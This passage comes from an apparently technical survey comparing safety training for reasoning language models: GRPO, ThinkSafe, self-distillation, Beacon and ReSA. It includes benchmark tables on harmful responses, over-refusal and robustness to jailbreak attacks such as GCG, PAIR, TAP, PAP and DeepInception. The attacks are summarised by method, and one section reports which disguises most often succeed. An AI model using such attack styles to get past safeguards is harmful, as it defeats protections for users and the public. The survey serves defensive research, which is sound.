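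A more serious concern is that the comparison may have been unfair to GRPO. Its reward did not depend on helpfulness, even for harmless prompts, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* had already found that a safety-only reward on harmful prompts works badly. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may not have suited both. With one small model and one run per method, the result shows that ThinkSafe can beat a plausible GRPO baseline with much less compute, but not that it beats GRPO in general.

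### Groups in which every rollout is unsafe

GRPO may also have no safe rollouts to reinforce on the hardest prompts, a weakness that ThinkSafe avoids. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a new method that starts from this problem.

Again let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is safe, and suppose that GRPO samples $G$ independent rollouts. All of them are safe with probability $p^G$, and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a mixed group, with at least one rollout of each kind, is what remains:

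$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is about 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. It is also 8% at $p = 0.99$, but there the model needs little correction. Larger groups raise the chance slowly, and at $p = 0.01$ it takes 69 rollouts to reach 50%.

If every rollout in a group gets the same yes-or-no reward, every advantage is zero, whether the rollouts all succeeded or all failed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models using plain GRPO with this kind of reward, all eight rollouts were unsafe in about half of the groups.

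The problem is less clear-cut with a finer-grained reward. Lee and colleagues' GRPO reward could take any value between 0 and 1, so eight harmful responses would rarely get identical scores. GRPO would then reinforce the least harmful ones. That might gradually move the model towards refusal, or it might reinforce differences in style that happened to raise the judge's score. In either case, the model gets no example of a good response.

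When the advantages are zero, any remaining pressure on the model comes from the other terms in the objective. Chen and colleagues include two, a KL penalty with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses, with weight $\lambda_H$. They consider a set of unsafe responses that all earn the same reward. On this set, training maximizes

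$$-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_H\,H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid q) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

The new probabilities are therefore the old ones raised to the power $\alpha$ and rescaled. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. If the model gave one piece of payment advice 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the optimal probabilities would be 75% and 25%. The model would be no safer, but its harmful answers would be more varied. Chen and colleagues call this "unsafe diversification". In their training runs,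 unsafe responses became more varied in meaning while the rate of unsafe responses stayed high.

But the proof leaves out safe responses, and including them could change the conclusion. Suppose the model refuses 1% of the time and otherwise always gives the same harmful answer. The same square-root rule would raise the refusal rate to about 9%, so a group of eight responses would more likely than not contain both refusals and harmful answers. However, a model can comply with a request in many ways, and much of the extra probability could go to those responses instead. Whether an entropy bonus helps or hurts depends on which responses the model can plausibly produce, and the rising variety that Chen and colleagues measured doesn't show that the bonus kept the model unsafe.

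### On-policy self-distillation

ThinkSafe gets around all-unsafe groups by generating safe examples in advance, but those examples come from the model as it was before training. On-policy self-distillation instead samples fresh responses throughout training, as GRPO does, and learns from a teacher's probabilities in place of a reward. Lee and colleagues include it as a third method. The student sees only the prompt $q$ and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the same prompt and, if it is harmful, the refusal instruction $c$ as well. At each token of the student's response, training reduces the difference between their predictions for the next token:

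$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

If all of the student's responses to the encoded request give payment advice, GRPO with a yes-or-no reward provides no training signal. Self-distillation can still provide one, because the teacher would assign more probability to words such as "But" or "Wait" at points where the student continues the advice. This signal is available at every token, whereas GRPO gives a whole response a single advantage. However, generating new responses and scoring them with the teacher is slow, so Lee and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens.

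*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version, OPSA, with ThinkSafe on five models, using prompts from the SafeChain dataset for both. Lee and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, whereas Fu and colleagues updated all the weights for both methods. The table shows the mean percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused.

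| Model | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Refusals, ThinkSafe | Refusals, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

OPSA gave fewer harmful responses on four of the five models and refused fewer harmless prompts on four. On Qwen3-1.7B, it gave far fewer harmful responses but refused far more harmless prompts. ThinkSafe's tendency to refuse harmless prompts barely shows on XSTest, where the same models refused only about 1% to 5% of the prompts.

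Fresh sampling may not explain all of OPSA's lead, because its teacher also had a better instruction. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. In a separate test of three instructions on each of three models, the instructions that made more unsafe answers safe always produced safer students. ThinkSafe used its original instruction. Running SFT on responses generated with the better instruction would show how much of OPSA's lead came from the instruction.

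Self-distillation can also lose its training signal, as GRPO does. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, had the teacher take over after the student had written part of an unsafe response. The longer that part was, the less often the teacher returned to a safe answer, so its corrections late in a long response are often useless. Their method starts with rollouts of 128 tokens and allows longer ones as the student improves. It also trains only on the tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal or starts to consider the risk, which are about 2% of the total.

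### Rankings across models

Chen and colleagues compared plain GRPO with ThinkSafe on four larger models. They trained the GRPO models themselves but took the ThinkSafe results almost unchanged from Lee and colleagues. The table's harmful-response column is the mean of HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the safety error also includes over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

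| Model and training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Before safety training | 29.8 | 0.8 | 22.58 |
| GRPO | 33.0 | 0.8 | 24.94 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.8 | 2.8 | 5.05 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Before safety training | 26.0 | 0.4 | 19.57 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 2.0 | 15.52 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.50 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B** | | | |
| Before safety training | 57.9 | 1.2 | 43.73 |
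| GRPO | 30.8 | 6.4 | 24.69 |
| ThinkSafe | 39.2 | 0.4 | 29.46 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B** | | | |
| Before safety training | 52.0 | 0.4 | 39.10 |
| GRPO | 13.0 | 25.6 | 16.12 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 19.09 |

ThinkSafe had a much lower safety error than GRPO on the two Qwen3 models, but GRPO had the lower error on the two DeepSeek models. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO scored 16.12% and ThinkSafe 19.09%, but the two trained models behaved very differently. The GRPO model gave about half as many harmful responses as the ThinkSafe model but refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Many developers would prefer the ThinkSafe model despite its higher error.

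The GRPO result for Qwen3-4B looks suspicious. Harmful responses fell by several points on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but rose from 8.31% to 31.95% on StrongREJECT, which contains the plainest requests. A misplaced decimal point could explain the rise. If the true figure were 3.2%, GRPO's safety error would be about 17.8%, lower than the original model's but still much higher than ThinkSafe's.

GRPO worked better on the DeepSeek models, possibly because more of their groups were mixed. These models started out much less safe and might be expected to produce more all-unsafe groups, but a model's average safety doesn't determine how many of its groups are mixed. A model that always answers half the prompts safely and the other half unsafely produces no mixed groups. A model that answers every prompt safely half the time has the same average safety, but 99% of its groups of eight are mixed.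 Qwen3-8B may be closer to the first model. In Yun and colleagues' samples, the safety of both its traces and its answers varied on fewer than a third of the prompts. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't compare the share of mixed groups between the two families.

ThinkSafe's weaker results on the DeepSeek models don't seem to come from a shortage of refusals. Llama Guard 3 rejected only 2.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's steered responses to harmful prompts, and 0.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. The training may have been too light. When Fu and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, ThinkSafe left the 8-billion-parameter model with 10.0% harmful responses rather than 24.9%. That is also lower than GRPO's 13.0%, but GRPO also used LoRA and might have improved as much with full training.

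Liu and colleagues ran a separate comparison that also covers self-distillation, and they found a different ranking of ThinkSafe and GRPO. Each cell gives the average harmful-response rate on four benchmarks, then the average over-refusal rate on two, both in percent. Plain self-distillation has neither EOPSA's changes nor OPSA's selected instruction.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
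|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.3 / 13.4 | 4.9 / 7.4 | 14.6 / 8.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 20.5 / 2.6 | 7.0 / 2.8 | 29.6 / 4.2 |
| Self-distillation, plain | 16.5 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 4.0 | 24.4 / 5.4 |
| Self-distillation, OPSA | 11.3 / 10.6 | 3.3 / 6.4 | 6.6 / 12.6 |
| Self-distillation, EOPSA | 8.9 / 6.2 | 1.9 / 6.2 | 3.9 / 14.6 |

In Liu and colleagues' test, GRPO led to fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe on all three models, including Qwen3-4B, for which Chen and colleagues had found the opposite by a wide margin. The reversal comes mostly from GRPO's results. On HarmBench, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO gave harmful responses to 2.0% of the prompts in Liu and colleagues' test and 32.6% in Chen and colleagues'. For ThinkSafe, the figures were 1.0% and 9.6%. Some of this reflects differences between the tests, because the original model also gave fewer harmful responses in Liu and colleagues' test (21.0%,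 compared with 38.2%), but that gap is too small to explain the change in GRPO's results.

The settings probably matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 1, 25 times the weight Lee and colleagues used, and a penalty that strong could have kept the model close to its unsafe starting point. Liu and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each run, which could favor a method whose results fluctuate during training. Because GRPO is this sensitive to its setup, neither comparison establishes which method makes a model safer. The results on over-refusal are more consistent. Models trained with ThinkSafe refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained with GRPO in six of these seven comparisons, and in the exception, Qwen3-4B in Chen and colleagues' test, both methods had low rates.

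### Beacon

Chen and colleagues' own method, Beacon, runs GRPO and supervised training together. For each harmful prompt, it adds an equally weighted SFT term to GRPO's objective, with a safe response that ThinkSafe generated as the target. Even if all eight rollouts comply with the encoded request, the model learns from one complete refusal with its reasoning.

Beacon changes GRPO in three other ways. The first is a filter that pairs the rollout with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in advantage. In a group with two refusals and six harmful responses, it keeps both refusals and four of the harmful responses. The filter concentrates training on clear contrasts, but it can't create a contrast in a group where every reward is the same.

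Next, harmful and harmless prompts have different rewards. A reward model scores each response for safety, $r_s$, utility, $r_u$, and honesty, $r_o$. For a harmful prompt the reward is $r_s$ alone. For a harmless one it is

$$r = \min\left(r_s,\ \frac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right)$$

A needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty gets an overall score of 0.5, while a useful answer with 0.8 on all three gets 0.8. Beacon also adds a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, to limit changes in the model's behavior where it was already helpful.

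Beacon had the lowest safety error on all four models: 1.69% on Qwen3-4B, 1.88% on Qwen3-8B, 16.26% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and 6.27% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Its over-refusal rate never exceeded 1.2%. It also had the best average reasoning scores and resisted optimized attacks well. GPT-6 and human annotators also judged the Qwen3-8B responses. Beacon came first and ThinkSafe second with both, as they did with Llama Guard 3.

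Beacon trains on ThinkSafe's refusals, so its lead over ThinkSafe is evidence for combining SFT with RL rather than replacing one with the other. Chen and colleagues also tested more familiar combinations and alternatives on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Safety error |
|---|---|
| DPO | 17.92 |
| GRPO | 15.52 |
| GRPO variants for weak or missing advantages (three) | 16.09 to 16.54 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.49 |
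| ThinkSafe | 4.50 |
| Beacon | 1.88 |

The three GRPO variants came from other areas of research, and some rebuild the advantages or add artificial samples to the group. None did better than plain GRPO. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a nonzero advantage isn't enough, because an all-unsafe group still contains no example of the right response.

The result for SFT followed by GRPO is the most relevant to a developer who already has a supervised model, but it is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained their models on ThinkSafe's data but do not specify which examples they used for the SFT stage in this row. If the stage was a full run of ThinkSafe, GRPO would have raised the safety error from about 4.5% to 12.5%, undoing more than half of the gain from SFT. If the stage was shorter or used other examples, the result is weak evidence about adding GRPO to ThinkSafe. The figures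 may also contain an error. The rates for HarmBench and WildJailbreak are both 23.24%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of WildJailbreak's 2,000 prompts.

An ablation on Qwen3-8B gives a better idea of what the supervised term contributes. The safety column shows the scores Chen and colleagues report, in percent, where lower is safer.

| Version of Beacon | Safety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
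| Filter only | 5.16 | 10.2 |
| Filter and supervised term | 2.36 | 14.4 |
| All parts except the supervised term | 4.68 | 1.6 |
| All parts except the filter | 5.42 | 1.4 |
| All parts except the separate rewards | 2.04 | 7.8 |
| All parts except the KL penalty on harmless prompts | 2.25 | 6.6 |
| All parts | 1.88 | 1.2 |

Adding the supervised term improved the safety score by 2.8 points, both with the filter alone and with all the other parts in place, where it removed 60% of the remaining error. With only the filter, the supervised term also raised over-refusal by about four points, but the separate rewards and the KL penalty more than offset this.

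The safety column can't measure the same thing in every row. The full version's 1.88% is the mean of the four benchmarks, including over-refusal. In the second row, over-refusal is 14.4%, so the same mean would be at least 3.6%, but the reported score is 2.36%. If the column leaves out over-refusal in some rows, the supervised term still reduces harmful responses, but by a less certain amount.

The filter's effect is even harder to explain. Plain GRPO had a safety error of 15.52%, while GRPO with only the filter had 5.16%. Dropping a quarter of the rollouts seems unlikely to reduce the error that much, particularly since removing the filter from the complete method raised it by only 3.5 points. The filtered version may have differed from the plain one in other ways, such as its reward. Whatever the reason, Beacon without supervised examples had an error of 4.68%, close to ThinkSafe's 4.50%,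 so most of Beacon's advantage over plain GRPO did not depend on those examples.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts during training. Adding the supervised term to the filter raised this share from 24.3% to 49.7%, as one would expect if the examples supplied a missing direction. With the separate rewards and the KL penalty in place, however, the share was 50.4% without the supervised term and 50.6% with it. The term still made the final model safer, so it can't have helped only by increasing the share of safe rollouts during training.

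## Defence against attack styles absent from training

A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark because its training data contained jailbreaks of the same kind. Attackers keep finding new kinds, so it also matters how well a model resists attacks its training did not cover. Researchers test this in three ways, and a good result on an easier test is weak evidence that the model will do well on a harder one.

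The easiest test uses new prompts in a style the model saw in training. Mou and colleagues, for example, trained on one part of Salad-Bench, a collection of harmful questions, and tested on another. A harder test uses a style absent from training, such as role-play templates given to a model that has learned only from plain questions. In the hardest test, an attacker keeps revising the prompt against the finished model until the model complies or the budget runs out. Such an attack can succeed even in a familiar style, because the attacker may find a version that the training examples did not include.

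The experiments below use attacks from GCG (token strings), AutoDAN (evolved texts), PAIR (repeated rewrites) and PAP (persuasive rewrites). Some also use TAP, which extends PAIR into a tree search that tries several rewrites at each step and drops the least promising.

The TARS evaluation used all of these attacks except TAP. The harmful training prompts, including those for the warm-up, came from three public datasets and rainbow teaming, and the researchers used none of the test attacks to generate them. They optimized every attack except PAP against each finished model, so most of the evaluation used attacks that were both absent from training and tailored to the model being tested.

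### TARS under GCG and PAIR

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* reports defence success, the share of attacks that fail to get a harmful response, for the GRPO and SFT models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. It separates responses with an intact reasoning format from those missing the marker that ends the reasoning. All figures are percentages, and the last column combines the two groups.

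| Attack and model | Intact format | Defence success, intact | Defence success, broken | Defence success, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, GRPO | 68.65 | 92.79 | 83.82 | 90.0 |
| GCG, SFT | 91.85 | 82.73 | 78.90 | 82.4 |
| PAIR, GRPO | 99.89 | 94.45 | – | about 94.4 |
| PAIR, SFT | 94.79 | 72.97 | – | 69.2 to 74.4 |

Each overall figure averages the success rates for intact and broken responses, weighted by how often each type occurs. For GRPO under GCG, this gives $0.6865 \times 92.79 + 0.3135 \times 83.82$, or about 90.0%. The range for SFT under PAIR covers every possible result for its few broken responses. GRPO leads by about 7.6 points under GCG and by 20 to 25 points under PAIR. Counting only intact responses would overstate the GCG lead at 10 points, because GCG broke the GRPO model's format nearly four times as often as the SFT model's.

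The researchers optimized GCG to produce a harmful answer immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, because targeting the final answer would have taken too much compute. This broke the response format. Some responses began with a harmful answer, closed the reasoning and ended with a safe answer. Others started to comply and then refused, or never finished reasoning.

If a response had a closing marker, only the text after it counted. A harmful answer in the reasoning followed by a refusal therefore counted as a successful defence, which is reasonable only if users can't see the reasoning.

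This scoring also affects the comparison between SFT with reasoning and RL without it. The SFT models were safer under GCG. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model can still give a safe final answer after the attack has taken over its reasoning, whereas a model without reasoning gives only one response. But part of the SFT models' advantage comes from the scoring, which ignores harmful text in the reasoning.

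Under PAIR, RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning. PAIR disguises the request in ordinary language and rarely disturbs the format, so a reasoning model has to recognize the disguise. The SFT model often missed it, even though its reasoning was usually complete. GRPO with reasoning did best under both PAIR and GCG. For future work, the researchers propose a stronger version of GCG that might narrow this lead, for example by targeting the opening of a reasoning trace that leads to a harmful answer.

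### Beacon under four attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon, which combines GRPO with supervised refusals, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench under GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP. The average attack success rate was 1.33% for Beacon, 6.58% for ThinkSafe (SFT on the model's own refusals) and 11.75% for plain GRPO.

ThinkSafe, the supervised-only model, resisted these attacks better than GRPO, which is the reverse of what TARS would suggest. The gap may carry over from their ordinary HarmBench results. Without any of these attacks, ThinkSafe gave far fewer harmful responses than GRPO on both Qwen3 models in Chen and colleagues' main comparison.

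The attacks may also have been weak. After GRPO training, the four models in the main comparison gave harmful responses to between 19% and 33% of the ordinary HarmBench prompts, more than the 11.75% recorded for GRPO under attack. An effective attack should raise the rate, so the low figures are less reassuring, though different prompts or a different judge could explain the drop. Chen and colleagues don't specify in the main text whether they optimized the attacks afresh against each trained model. Beacon had the lowest attack success under GCG, PAIR and TAP, and tied with SFT on SafeChain under AutoDAN. SafeChain was one of the weakest datasets on the ordinary prompts, so the AutoDAN test probably didn't separate the models well.

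### ReSA

A clearer way to study unfamiliar attacks is to include some styles in training and leave others out. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, released September 2025, revised March 2026) does this for both SFT and GRPO. Its dataset, ReSA, trains a model to draft a short summary of its intended answer, check the summary against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. The idea is that the answer usually reveals the purpose of a request even when the request is disguised. For the encoded payment request, the draft would mention payment methods that the police cannot trace, so the check would no longer depend on recognising the harm in the encoded text.

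ReSA has 80,426 examples. Most of the prompts come from WildJailbreak, and about 17,000 come from three attacks: PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer mutates human-written jailbreak templates and keeps the ones that work. The jailbreak-style prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak. An uncensored model wrote the intended answers to the harmful requests.

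The SFT version makes two passes over the examples. The RL version uses only the prompts, with an instruction to follow the same draft-and-check procedure. It runs GRPO for ten passes with eight rollouts per prompt. Llama Guard 3 rewards both safe drafts and safe final answers, and another model penalizes refusals of harmless requests.

Cao and colleagues tested both versions on StrongREJECT requests under six attacks. Three of them, TAP, ReNeLLM and DeepInception, were absent from ReSA. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another scenario, while DeepInception hides it in nested fiction. The table shows attack success in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in the reward. Two further SFT models help separate the effects of reasoning and attack coverage. One was trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without reasoning, and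 the other on the 63,000 ReSA examples left after removing those that use PAIR, PAP or GPTFuzzer.

| Attack | Original model | SFT without reasoning | ReSA SFT, without the three attacks | ReSA SFT, full | ReSA RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Included in full ReSA** | | | | | |
| PAIR | 67.1 | 39.9 | 22.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| PAP | 27.8 | 19.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 62.9 | 0.6 | 24.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
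| **Absent from ReSA** | | | | | |
| TAP | 73.5 | 52.1 | 21.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 73.8 | 24.3 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepInception | 28.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

RL did better than full SFT on five attacks and equally well on ReNeLLM. SFT was no worse on the absent attacks, where it averaged 4.6%, than on the included ones, where it averaged 4.9%. RL's average lead was 4.4 points on the included attacks and 3.4 on the absent ones. If SFT had merely memorized the attack styles in its data, RL's lead should have been much larger on the absent attacks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern with Llama Guard as the judge.

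Adding the three attacks to the SFT data also reduced the success rate of two attacks absent from that data, from 21.1% to 9.9% for TAP and from 7.3% to 3.2% for ReNeLLM. Some transfer to TAP is unsurprising because it is similar to PAIR, but ReNeLLM works quite differently. The added examples also made the dataset larger, which may have contributed.

The benefit of reasoning was less consistent. Even when trained without examples from PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, ReSA SFT beat SFT without reasoning on five of the six attacks, using about a quarter as many examples. Under GPTFuzzer, however, its attack success rate was 24.9%, compared with 0.6% for SFT without reasoning. Adding only 779 GPTFuzzer examples to the training data, along with examples from PAIR and PAP, lowered ReSA SFT's rate to 4.2%.

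The form of the reasoning mattered too. Cao and colleagues used the same prompts to train a version of deliberative alignment in which the model checks the request directly, without drafting an answer. PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 15.3% of the time against this version and 10.2% of the time against ReSA SFT, as measured with Llama Guard. Both models were trained with SFT, so the difference came from the training examples.

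On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ReSA SFT, HarmBench's classifier found a harmful response to 3.8% of those ready-made PAIR prompts. When Cao and colleagues ran PAIR against the trained model itself, the rate rose to 9.9%. The training data included PAIR examples, so the model had more trouble with a familiar attack style once the attacker could adapt to its responses. The RL version stayed at 0.3% in both tests.

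RL also changed how the defence works. Cao and colleagues scored the safety of the drafts from 0 to 1 under three attacks and on plain requests. The average was 0.79 after SFT and 0.995 after RL, so the RL model rarely drafted anything unsafe for the check to catch. It seems to recognize the harm earlier, which its reward encouraged. This didn't make the RL model over-cautious. On XSTest, the Qwen model refused 0.4% of the safe prompts after RL and 3.6% after SFT, although the refusal reward used XSTest's own definition of a refusal.

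In ReSA, RL is therefore clearly more robust than SFT, but much of that lead may come from longer training. RL trained on 80 rollouts per prompt, while SFT trained twice on one written response per prompt. Cao and colleagues also tested only the SFT version against GCG. In a test of 50 requests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GCG succeeded 42% of the time against the original model and 2% after SFT. RL might do as well, but the TARS results are a reason not to assume that resistance to PAIR predicts resistance to GCG.

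### Supervised training on plain harmful requests

ReSA's training data included many disguised requests, even when particular attacks were missing. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave SFT a harder test by training only on plain harmful instructions and ordinary helpful ones. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for the harmful instructions, following guidelines that included breaking the problem into steps and giving each step a safety score. The researchers kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then removed the guidelines from the prompts before training. As a control, they trained the same models on direct refusals.

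The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for two base versions of Llama 3.1. Jailbreak Chat is a set of prompts that people shared online, SelfCipher prompts the model to communicate in a supposed cipher, and Past Tense rephrases a request as a question about the past.

| Attack | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
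| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| SelfCipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past Tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| PAP | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on direct refusals and SFT on reasoning both worked on plain requests. Against the attacks, SFT on direct refusals generalized badly, while SFT on reasoning nearly eliminated failures under Jailbreak Chat and SelfCipher. The model had seen neither attack style in its safety training, so memorized examples can't explain this result. PAP and PAIR still succeeded often, PAIR even against the 70-billion-parameter model.

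Wang, Qin and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR prompts invented a role or scenario. When they added a guideline about this to the test-time prompt, attack success fell to 14% on the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 4% on the larger one. The models trained on direct refusals hardly benefited. The researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attack's successes, so these lower figures don't measure defence against an unknown attack. PAIR prompts also somewhat resemble TARS's training prompts, because its rainbow-teaming prompts included role play.

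Attack success depended heavily on the quality of the teacher's traces. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning instead of GPT-4o, attack success against the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 4% to 37% under Jailbreak Chat and from 0% to 18% on plain requests. A fuller set of guidelines lowered these rates to 12.5% and 2%. Someone who tested only the weaker traces might have concluded that SFT can't generalize.

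Sampling several responses per prompt suggested that RL could improve the models further. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model failed on 44% of PAP prompts when it gave one response to each, but when it gave eight, all eight were unsafe on only 24% of prompts. Many prompts would therefore give GRPO both safe and unsafe rollouts. Wang, Qin and colleagues also drew up to 128 responses per prompt and took the falling failure rate as evidence that models already have the safety knowledge they need. That inference is weaker, because a model with a 1% chance of refusing each time would refuse at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time.

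Methods other than RL could also be added to reasoning SFT. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PAP attacks succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning SFT, but only 4% with circuit breakers and 2% with latent adversarial training, both of which work on a model's internal activations. However, latent adversarial training made the model refuse 20% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 8% for reasoning SFT.

### Memorizing and generalizing

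The idea that RL generalizes better than SFT to unfamiliar situations owes much to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Its experiments used synthetic tasks, and its supervised examples had no long reasoning traces. The TARS results fit this idea, and the TARS paper reports that SFT "easily overfits" to prompts like those in its training data. The results from ReSA and from Wang, Qin and colleagues fit it less well, because SFT on reasoning generalized to attacks absent from the training data.

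Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, examined when training on reasoning in one field improves performance in others. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces and correct answers, then tested them in other fields. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. Most of the transfer came later, and by the end of eight passes the model had recovered on instruction following and improved considerably in science and coding.

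More passes over fewer examples also worked better than one pass over many. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Cao and colleagues' safety results are consistent with this, since 15 passes over 500 ReSA examples gave nearly the same protection as the full dataset.

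Trace quality and model size also mattered. Short human-written solutions of mixed quality made the models worse in other fields. Good traces from a simple arithmetic game improved Qwen3-14B's results in mathematics, coding and science, apparently because they taught it to backtrack and check its work. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or nothing from the mathematics traces, even in mathematics. It wrote long responses but seemed to copy the appearance of reasoning more than its substance.

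Given these findings, the weak SFT results in TARS could have several causes. Its model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its R1 traces had no safety filter. The learning rate may also have been poorly chosen. Ren and colleagues saw broad overfitting when they held the rate at $10^{-4}$ for 16 passes, whereas ReSA SFT generalized well with a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ on models with seven and eight billion parameters. Too little training is a less likely cause, because doubling the number of passes in TARS did not help.

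Model size alone doesn't favour RL, though. GRPO worked well on the small model in TARS, but it made almost no difference on average to the small students that Pathmanathan and Huang trained. Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen3-14B, using the same problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, in mathematics and other subjects. They don't conclude that SFT is generally superior, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to its reward. Since the benchmarks tested reasoning ability, the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

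SFT can generalize in harmful ways too. Training on the mathematics traces made all three of Ren and colleagues' main models more likely to answer harmful requests, although the data contained none. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long traces did much less harm. Ren and colleagues also checked responses to harmful requests for signs that the model was talking itself into complying, for example by calling the request educational. These signs appeared in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without the long traces and 67.3% after training with them. They hypothesize that the model learns to persist through obstacles and then treats its own refusal as one.

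Training on reasoning steps alone may not be enough to defend a model against unfamiliar attacks. In an ablation with a small dataset, Wang, Qin and colleagues found that training on traces with only step-by-step reasoning gave an attack success rate of 30.0% under Jailbreak Chat, barely below the 31.5% for direct refusals. Adding reflections and safety scores to the traces lowered the rate to 11.0%, but the model sometimes carried out plans it had given very low scores. When the traces also based the final answer on the lowest score, the rate fell to 4.5%.

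## Mathematics and coding ability after safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the term "safety tax" after measuring the effect on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. All three came from the same Qwen chat model but had different reasoning training. The researchers ran five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful prompts, paired either with reasoning traces from SafeChain or with direct refusals, which replaced the reasoning with a short fixed text. Neither set included harmless prompts.

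The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, in percent. AIME24 has 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of 1,000 test questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Stage | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 65.20 | 40.40 | 16.7 |
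| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 91.60 | 58.59 | 60.4 |
| Then SFT on direct refusals | 13.33 | 48.80 | 35.35 | 0.8 |
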